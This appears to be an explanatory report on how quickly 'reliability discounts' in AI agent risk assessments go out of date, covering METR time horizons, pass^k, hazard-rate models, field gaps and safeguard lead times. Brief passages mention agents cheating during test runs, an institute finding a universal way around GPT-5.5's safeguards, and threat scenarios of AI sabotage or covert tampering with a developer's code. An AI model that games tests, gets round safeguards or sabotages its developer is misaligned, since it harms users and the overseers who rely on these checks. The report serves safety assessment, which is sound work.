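# How quickly reliability discounts in AI agent risk assessments go out of date

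## What is a reliability discount, and how can one go out of date?

A reliability discount, also called a friction discount, is the amount by which an assessor lowers an estimate of the danger from an AI agent because the agent is inconsistent or does worse in real use than on tests. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers may apply one when they judge whether an agent could complete a harmful task, such as a cyberattack. A discount describes an agent at one moment, so it can go out of date as the agent changes.

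An agent is an AI model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as calling tools over many turns, changing the state of whatever they are working on, and adapting to the results. The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness"), runs the commands that the model writes, returns the results, keeps a memory of earlier steps and starts the next step. The same model may perform quite differently in a different scaffold.

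A capability assessment tests what an agent can do. One of the best-known assessors is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its procedure. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold that suits it, and fix failures unrelated to ability. This process of drawing out a model's best performance is called elicitation. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set and look for runs in which it cheated or ran out of computing budget.

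Test results matter because they help determine whether AI has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who, after reading her colleagues' November 2026 report on the company, thought this threshold looked already crossed. As her tentative phrasing shows, deciding from test results whether a threshold has been crossed takes a lot of judgement, and a reliability discount is applied at this step.

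Safeguards are measures that keep a dangerous capability from doing harm. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes several that OpenAI relied on when it released GPT-5.5 to the public. The model refuses worrying hacking requests from ordinary users, vetted users can get such requests answered, and the company monitors traffic and bans suspicious accounts. Developers also restrict their own work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026 after tests of its Astra model.

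### Inconsistent success

A reliability discount has two parts, which rest on different evidence and can shrink at different speeds. One is the reliability gap, the distance between succeeding sometimes and succeeding dependably. The everyday case is a colleague who gets a job right today and gets the same job wrong tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, use that comparison to explain why an average success rate is a poor description of an agent: the average may be high while nobody can tell which attempt will fail. (They also speak of a reliability "discount", but mean something else by it, the leniency that people can afford towards a tool whose output a human checks.)

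To measure the gap, assessors need a measure of task difficulty. METR uses task length, meaning the time a skilled human takes to do the task. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. Both come from a curve that relates success to task length, and the 80% horizon is always shorter because agents do better on shorter tasks. In this report, the reliability gap is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon, or by the horizon at some other, stricter success rate. For example, a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour has a reliability gap of four.

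A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long the agent runs unattended. METR points out that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate applies across tasks of that length, so the agent's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of a little over two hours succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

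That mixture is why a second pair of measures uses repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, introduced pass^k, the stricter measure, because a service agent has to get it right for every customer.

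If an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding four times in a row (pass^4) is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@4) is 1 − 0.2⁴, or about 99.8%.

That calculation assumes the attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives both formulas and shows that if the attempts share some hidden circumstance, the chance of an unbroken run of successes is at least as high as the simple formula gives. In the extreme case, an agent always succeeds on four tasks out of five and never succeeds on the fifth. It also averages 80%, but its pass^4 and pass@4 across the five tasks are both 80%, and anyone who has seen the tasks before can predict exactly which one it will fail. The GPT-5 results lie somewhere between this case and full independence. An assessor who runs each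 task only once cannot tell which of the two is closer, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes published work for commonly relying on single runs.

The relevant measure of reliability depends on the harmful task. If an agent can retry unnoticed and can tell when it has succeeded, one success in k attempts is enough, so inconsistency offers little protection. If a single mistake would raise an alarm, the agent has to succeed every time, and the same inconsistency is a real obstacle. An agent can therefore deserve a large discount for one kind of attack and almost none for another, which makes a discount hard to check unless it specifies the task as well as the agent.

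### Clean tests and messy conditions

The other part of the discount is the field gap, the further factor by which performance falls between clean test tasks and messy real conditions. METR's November 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on a discount of this kind. It gives the example of agents that solved many hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party.

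Running a vending machine can be harder for an AI agent than an hour of programming, partly because of how people build tests. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer scores every answer in METR's tasks, which rules out work that calls for taste or judgement. No other agents help or compete, few tasks involve a scarce resource, and few penalise mistakes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, adds that in real workplaces the goal may shift halfway through, and people can disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, mention that developers also sometimes tune models to tests in ways that carry over poorly to real use.

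The apparent size of the field gap depends heavily on what one compares. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons projected from test scores with horizons for the work that agents do inside two AI companies. Both are set at 80% success, so the reliability gap doesn't affect the comparison. The projected horizon is 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Those ratios probably overstate the effect of messiness alone, because METR times people who are new to the project. According to an estimate cited in the same essay, an expert in the particular field might need only a tenth as long. If the full tenfold correction applies, a factor of three or four remains. The projected horizons were also extrapolated from a general index of capability, because nobody had measured them directly.

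The field gap also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents, working on their own, succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. An assessor who had only the 25% figure would apply a far larger discount than one who had only the 79% figure. To assess a threat, an assessor needs the figure for the work that most resembles the steps of the attack, but often nobody has that figure.

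The two parts partly overlap. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' performance drops substantially when somebody rewords the instructions without changing their meaning. An assessor could treat that drop as inconsistency or as an effect of messy conditions, and the choice matters little as long as the assessor counts it only once. Results from real work already include any inconsistency the agents show there, so an assessor who starts from those results and then subtracts more for unreliability may discount the same weakness twice.

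### How a discount goes out of date

A reliability discount most obviously goes out of date when a better model appears. The new model may fail less often or cope better with messy conditions, so even a careful assessment of its predecessor no longer describes the agent that people use. In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors found that yearly editions of the International AI Safety Report, a survey for policymakers backed by 30 countries, could not keep up, and they published an update between editions.

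The public release date is a poor marker of when this happens. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarises METR's finding that much of Anthropic's internal research used unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October of that year. An outsider who assessed only Anthropic's public models that autumn would have missed the models its staff were using for much of their research. For risks that arise inside a developer, such as the theft of a model or sabotage by one, the discount has to be based on the internal model.

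A discount can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because somebody learns to use it better. Anthropic reports that scaffold design substantially affects agents that write software over long sessions, and describes an arrangement in which one agent plans, another builds and a third evaluates the result. Running more attempts can also help. If a model solves a problem one time in five, a scaffold that launches many attempts and can dependably recognise a successful one turns an unreliable agent into a fairly reliable system. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats the difference between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign of solutions that a model can already produce, but not consistently. The paper also notes that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after more training.

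Other discounts were too large from the start. These fail when someone measures the agent better, even though the agent itself has not changed. Small samples are one cause. Suppose that an agent has a one-in-ten chance of completing some dangerous task. The probability that it fails all of six independent runs is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53%, so an assessor who writes "cannot do this" after six failures in six runs will misjudge such an agent more often than not.

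Errors in measuring task length are another cause. METR takes the length of most tasks from the people who finished them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, also took into account the people who tried and failed, and the agents' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A horizon that is too short is an error in the starting figure, not in the discount, but the assessor subtracts the discount from that figure, so either a short horizon or an overly large discount makes the final estimate of risk too low. The same reanalysis found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some discounts may therefore be too small.

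### Duration against lead time

A safeguard's lead time is the time from the decision to prepare it to the day it works, which can be some time after the day it exists. According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert effort to find a universal way around GPT-5.5's protections. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly verify the final version.

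The rest of this report compares this lead time with the duration of the discount, which is the time from the assessment until the agent or its successor becomes reliable enough to cross the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessor correctly finds an agent too unreliable to carry out a certain attack, that this finding will hold for five months, and that the safeguard against the attack takes nine months to put in place. A developer who starts work on the safeguard on the day of the assessment will have four months without protection, while one who takes the finding as permission to wait, and starts when it lapses, will have nine.

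The assessor in this example made no mistake. A discount can be correct when it is made and still be a poor guide to when safeguards must be ready, because it describes only present reliability, and the schedule for safeguards depends on how reliability changes. Some assessors do look ahead. METR extended its judgement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to the following six months, on the condition that existing trends held. If a discount doesn't state a period like this, a developer can't tell from it whether there is time to wait.

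## How large is the gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding dependably?

On METR's software tasks, most leading agents have an 80% horizon between a quarter and a sixth as long as their 50% horizon. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon, and estimates of it for the same agent can differ by a factor of six depending on the choice of curve. Both facts follow from how METR turns test results into horizons.

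### From test results to a horizon

METR's current test set has about 230 tasks, which take a person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. For each task, METR has a human time and the share of the agent's attempts that succeeded. It then finds the S-shaped curve that best relates the two. METR (2026), in a March research note on its modelling choices, writes the curve out. In a slightly rearranged form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

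p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The fit picks two numbers for each agent, h and b. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half whatever the value of b, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope b sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer. (Plotted against the logarithm of task time, so that each doubling of length takes up the same space, this is the standard logistic curve.)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

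t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is 4^(−1/b) times the 50% horizon, and the reliability gap is 4^(1/b). The gap is four when the slope b is 1, and larger when the slope is shallower.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the models they tested are now old. Zhao (2026) refitted the curve to METR's public data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. His slopes imply gaps of between a factor of 4 and a factor of 10 for ten more recent models, with the largest for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5, they imply a factor of 5.7 on METR's current tasks but only 3.5 on its earlier set. The gap therefore depends partly on the tasks, and an assessor can't apply it to another kind of work without checking.

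The tenfold gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons is probably too large. One curve has to fit all the results, so a few failures on trivially easy tasks flatten it. METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. A few failures on easy tasks therefore accounted for more than half of the measured gap.

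Errors in the human times have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Some tasks listed as short are really long, and when the agent fails them, its record on short tasks looks worse than it is. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6 this gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a sixfold gap. With three other curves, and with or without the tasks that METR has made public, the gap ranged from 4.4 to 6. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain, but the old range of four to six still seems fair.

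METR (2026) gives two further cautions in a January post on the limits of its method. Because two numbers determine the entire curve, better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon even if the agent does no worse on easy ones. The 50% horizon that an assessor starts from is also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, an elevenfold range that is wider than the reliability discount an assessor would apply.

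### From 80% to 99%

An attack that a single mistake would ruin may need a success rate well above 80%. Extrapolating from 80% to 99% requires an assumption about how agents fail.

The simplest assumption, made by Toby Ord in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), is that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of a fatal error in each minute of human-equivalent work, given that it has made none so far. The agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life, so if it gets through one day's work half the time, it gets through two days' work a quarter of the time. Three stretches at 80% each give 0.8³, or about 51%, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter.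 Ord judged by eye that his curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's, with one parameter to fit instead of two.

METR's curve and the constant-hazard model give different 99% horizons for an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. On METR's curve, the fivefold gap between those two horizons fixes the slope, since 4^(1/b) = 5 means that 1/b = ln 5 / ln 4, or about 1.161. At 99% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, so the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon is 99^1.161, or about 207, and the agent's 99% horizon is 87 seconds. With a constant hazard, the ratio is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69, which gives a 99% horizon of a little over four minutes. That ratio is the same for every agent because the model has only one adjustable parameter. The model also predicts an 80% horizon of 97 minutes for this agent, instead of the actual 60.

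By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* relies on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, the next simplest model of failure over time after a constant hazard. Its extra parameter, the shape, is 1 when the hazard is constant, below 1 when the hazard falls as the task goes on, and above 1 when it rises. Hamilton found shapes below 1 for every AI model, clustered around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With these shapes, a person would do better than an agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

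The table shows the gap between the 50% horizon and the horizons at stricter success rates. Both two-number curves are set so that the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 13 | 15 |
| 95% | 14 | 31 | 40 |
| 99% | 69 | 207 | 408 |

Hamilton's own fits differed far more than this. His Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, although the logistic curve fitted slightly better overall. Curves that match at both 50% and 80% differ only about twofold at 99%, so his must have differed at lower success rates too. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, and the table supports this.

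### Do agents fail less as a task goes on?

If the hazard (the chance of failing at the next step) falls as an attack goes on, an agent that gets through the opening steps of a long intrusion will probably finish it. If the hazard rises, long operations are harder for agents than you would expect from their record on short ones.

Zhao, a data scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, proved in November 2026 that horizon curves cannot show whether an agent's hazard falls during a task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its chance of success halves with every hour of task length on half of the tasks and with every ten hours on the rest. It succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would then predict about 4% success at ten hours, but the agent actually succeeds on 25%, nearly all of them from the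 easier half. The pooled curve therefore makes the hazard appear to fall, even though it is constant on each task.

Zhao proves that if the slope b of METR's curve is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards could have produced it exactly. More generally, a curve with slope b is compatible with any Weibull shape within tasks that is at least b. A slope of 0.8 could therefore come from hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within tasks, and only a slope above 1 implies that they rise. A slope of 1 corresponds to a reliability gap of four, so nearly all the gaps that METR has measured on its current tasks are in the range where the curve can't distinguish these three cases. Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the derivation, but the proof follows closely from long-established results in statistics, and Ord had mentioned the same difficulty in a footnote to his first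 paper.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task, for example, should be as likely as one success on a two-hour task of the same kind. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than a fresh one-hour run, so two one-hour successes are as likely as one success on a task shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, they are as likely as one success on a task longer than two hours.

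Zhao ran this test on METR's data. In the older release, the five leading models were as likely to succeed twice on a task as to succeed once on a task only 1.2 to 1.35 times as long. Every confidence interval excluded a factor of two, which points to rising hazards. In the newer release, the results also pointed to rising hazards for nine of ten leading models when he used all pairs of runs, but for none of the ten when he used only the tasks that METR had timed with people. No model showed a clearly falling hazard in any of his main analyses.

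The test depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Repeated runs must be independent of each other, which they wouldn't be if they shared a fault in the testing equipment. Zhao partly guards against this by comparing runs launched at different times. The mix of easy and hard tasks must also be the same at every length. Interpreting the result as a hazard further requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task carried on for another hour. The same pattern appears if difficulty for agents grows faster than human time does.

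Lengthening a single task avoids that last assumption. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) does this with nine older models on synthetic tasks. In one task, the agent follows a hidden chain in which each step reveals the next. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time at four steps, 67% of the time at eight and 27% at sixteen. A constant hazard that gives 67% at eight steps would give 82% at four and 45% at sixteen, so on this task the hazard rose as the chain got longer. The samples look small, since every success rate for this task is a multiple of one fifteenth. Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last third. This drop is weaker evidence of a rising hazard than it seems, because it includes steps taken after the agent had already gone wrong, whereas a hazard rate counts only first failures.

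The claim that hazards fall has lost most of its support, though none of this shows that they rise for current agents on realistic work.

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, but it has about 230 tasks in total. A smaller set could easily miss the kind of task the agent fails. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. Kwa and colleagues had already declined to report 95% horizons for similar reasons.

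METR's March note cites research in which people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, so a 99% standard is close to the limit of human reliability.

An assessor who argues that an attack needs 99% reliability, and that the agent's 99% horizon is only a minute or two, is therefore relying on the choice of curve. The argument may be right, but the horizon at 99% has not been measured. Moving from 80% to 99% multiplies the discount by about 40 on METR's curve and by 22 with a constant hazard.

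### What repeated runs add

GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each task in the last group, its chance of four successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is about 35%. If it had a 50% chance on every task, the figure would be 6%.

The same pattern appears in METR's data. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. He also cites Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. On average across models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's older data and 2.39 times shorter in the newer data.

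If agents either always or never solved a given task, requiring four straight successes instead of one would not shorten the horizon, and the ratio would be 1. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, a 50% chance of four straight successes would require an 84% success rate on each run. On a logistic curve with a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, that would shorten the horizon about sevenfold. The measured ratios of 2.3 to 2.4 are closer to the first case, so much of the fivefold gap reflects tasks that the agent can't do at all. An assessor who reads the gap as inconsistency on each task will overstate how often an agent that has succeeded once would fail the next time.

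Agents are still inconsistent on other tests. Princeton researchers found a substantial difference between pass@k and pass^k for every model they tested, and agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of ten models over more than 23,000 runs, found that inconsistency depends on how strong the model is. The results of the four best models varied more than twice as much on long tasks as on short ones. The six weaker models showed little or no such increase because they mostly failed the long tasks, so even a weak agent can have very consistent results.

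Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long once differences between tasks are taken into account. Moss used a model from educational testing that gives each task its own difficulty, partly set by human time and partly random. An 80% horizon can then be defined as the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, or as the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length. The second horizon is much shorter, because very hard tasks pull the average success rate down more than very easy ones push it up. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss got 21 minutes on the first definition and 0.8 minutes on the second, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes.

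People who work on METR's model disputed this in the comments. One pointed out that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including unusually hard ones, so its figure should be closer to the second definition than the first. Moss admitted misdescribing METR's method but did not accept that METR's number is the random-task horizon. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the second definition was the right one, and had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

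He attributed the disagreement to Moss's inclusion of tasks whose human times are only estimates. Only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who completed them. When an estimate is badly wrong, a task looks unusually hard or easy for its length, and Moss's model treats that error as real variation in difficulty. This explanation seems more likely, and METR's own noise correction also lengthened most of its 80% horizons. The case for a tenfold error is weak, but a twofold error is quite possible, with agents being more reliable than METR reports.

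### The size of the field gap

The gap in the field is harder to quantify. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it, but its summary gives no figure.

Kwa and colleagues scored the messiness of their longer tasks by counting 16 features of real work that they expected to cause trouble, such as a limited resource, a novel situation or the need to coordinate in real time. Each feature lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. On a logistic curve with a fivefold reliability gap, one extra feature shortens the 50% horizon by about a third, and three shorten it by a factor of about 3.4.

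These numbers can't be extrapolated far beyond the tasks tested. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than eight, while the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. If each additional feature had the same 8-point effect, agents would almost certainly fail at such work, but no task in the set was messy enough to test that. The effect may also be overestimated, since the researchers picked features that they already believed agents struggled with.

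Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty outside METR's kinds of task. METR's January post reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves viewing a screen and operating a computer, largely because agents interpret images poorly. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and an agent's chance of completing it, though price should roughly reflect the hours involved. *Beyond pass@1* found that longer structured data extraction tasks were hardly any harder for agents than shorter ones.

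Familiarity with the work also makes a large difference. Kwa and colleagues gave people and agents real issues from METR's codebase, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Adding simple comments to ten files, for example, took the maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and the agents failed in all 30 attempts. An agent's horizon measured in maintainers' time is therefore roughly 5 to 18 times shorter than its published horizon.

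Whether to apply that factor depends on the threat. An intruder in an unfamiliar network starts with about as little context as a contractor, so METR's horizons may need little correction for familiarity for that threat. Tampering with a developer's own code without being noticed requires much of what its maintainers know, so a discount of this size is easier to defend in that case.

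## How fast is agent reliability improving?

On software tasks with checkable answers, the best 80% horizon has doubled about every four months since early 2025, roughly as fast as the best 50% horizon. Agents are improving more slowly in real work. Agents' consistency, measured separately from their capability, has improved only a little.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR published its latest measurements of public models on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10).

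METR's headline figures are for 50% success, so the working-week figure is most likely a 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is usually a quarter to a sixth as long. If that ratio still holds for tasks this long, the 80% horizon is about 7 to 10 hours.

METR also added more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement, and the models did badly on those. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article links this weakness to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Developers can apply it easily where a computer checks the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but not where success is vague or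 slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

These results show that agents' judgement is poor, but not how fast it is improving. Poor judgement also protects against some attacks more than others. An agent finds out at once whether a stolen password works, but it may never find out whether a defender has noticed it.

### Earlier doubling times

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025. They found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and suspected that it had grown faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR repeated the estimates on a larger set of tasks. The table shows how the doubling time of the best 50% horizon depends on the task set and the starting date.

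| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Larger set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The two figures in the first row match partly because METR did not retest the oldest models and reused their original scores.)

A later starting date gives a faster pace, which suggests that progress sped up. But the measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth, although the agents had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes make the trend steeper because the GPT-4 models are near its start and GPT-5 is near its end. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and considers the new set better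 overall.

Projected over a year, a doubling time of 131 days multiplies the horizon by about 7, while one of 89 days multiplies it by about 17. The doubling time reported in November, 3.6 months (about 110 days), is longer than the 89 days from January, but METR had changed its tasks again, so the two figures don't show a slowdown.

### The best 80% horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, reports a similar trend for the 80% horizon. Witkin, who criticizes METR's method, also describes the two rates of improvement as similar.

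If the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace, the reliability gap stays the same size while agents become more reliable at any particular task. On METR's curve with a fivefold gap, an agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time will succeed 88% of the time after one doubling, 93% after two and 96% after three. Its 80% horizon will then be eight times as long, but it will still fail one in five tasks of that length. An assessor who looks only at the hardest tasks an agent can do will therefore always find it unreliable, even if it has become dependable at the tasks that were hardest for it a year earlier.

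For individual models, the two horizons have moved together much less neatly.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Reliability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 27 minutes | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | about 10 |
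| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours | about 4 hours | about 4 |

The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of LessWrong posts that gives the previous best 80% horizon as 20 minutes. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The four-hour figure for Mythos Preview is a round number from a chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

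OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in the same month as Opus 4.5, had a longer 80% horizon, which METR put at about 32 minutes. The best 80% horizon therefore slightly more than doubled between February and November 2025, from 15 to 32 minutes, while the best 50% horizon grew almost fivefold. Over the next five months or so, the best 80% horizon rose more than sevenfold, or about sixfold if the true figure for Mythos Preview is nearer three hours. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, it doubled every three and a half to four months.

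Extending the 2025 trend by five months would have given an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. In August 2025, one reply to tdo's post took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress in which the horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter correctly expected that no model that year would have a horizon eight times as long as GPT-5's, but Mythos Preview reached about that level a few months later.

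METR's method may account for part of the slow growth in 2025. The Decoder interpreted the Opus 4.5 result as a sign that the model had mainly improved on long tasks. But because METR fits a single curve to all the results, that improvement may itself have lowered the 80% horizon, and Opus 4.5 may have been more reliable on short tasks than its 27-minute horizon suggests. The single curve probably also exaggerates the later jump, since a model's 80% horizon can rise sharply when it stops failing a few easy tasks.

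METR also changed its tasks in January 2026, in the middle of the series. The change raised the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 by only 11%, so it probably explains little of the later rise, but it could matter more for comparisons with GPT-5.

In a discussion of *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the faster trend, one commenter considered the idea that tasks an agent completes 50% of the time today become tasks it completes 80% of the time later, but objected that the 50% and 80% time horizons had historically risen together. The long-run record supports this objection. Over a few months, though, the 80% horizon can grow slowly or quickly, so an assessor can't conclude from a slow stretch that reliability has stopped improving.

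In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus accepts that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape as the 50% one, but points out that there is no data at 95% or 99%. An assessor can infer little about those rates from the figures above. On METR's curve, the implied 99% horizon was about 7 seconds for Opus 4.5 and about 10 minutes for Mythos Preview. Few people would believe that dependable performance improved more than eightyfold in five months, and most of that change comes from the slope of the fitted curve.

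### Consistency measured apart from accuracy

The strongest evidence that reliability is improving slowly comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on structured customer-service tasks and open-ended reasoning tasks. Accuracy climbed steadily, but their overall reliability score rose only slightly. The Princeton group's summary of the findings reports moderate gains on the structured tasks and barely any on the open-ended ones. The leading developers' models had similar scores, so the slow progress isn't limited to one company.

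Rabanser and colleagues designed their twelve metrics to be independent of accuracy. Their measure of outcome consistency shows how this works. They run each task several times, find the success rate p, and calculate

C = (2p − 1)²

C is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall score is the average of C across all tasks. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect score, because its results are completely predictable.

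The same improvement can therefore produce different results on METR's measure and this one. Suppose an old agent always solves 20% of tasks, solves another 20% half the time, and never solves the rest. Its successor always solves 60%, solves another 20% half the time, and never solves the rest. Accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, and the chance of four successes in a row on a randomly chosen task rises from 21% to 61%. Outcome consistency stays at 0.8 because each agent has mixed results on 20% of tasks.

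Consistency can fall while an agent improves. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to zero. This may help explain why the Princeton group found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The group's own explanation, which could also be true, is that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their attempts vary more.

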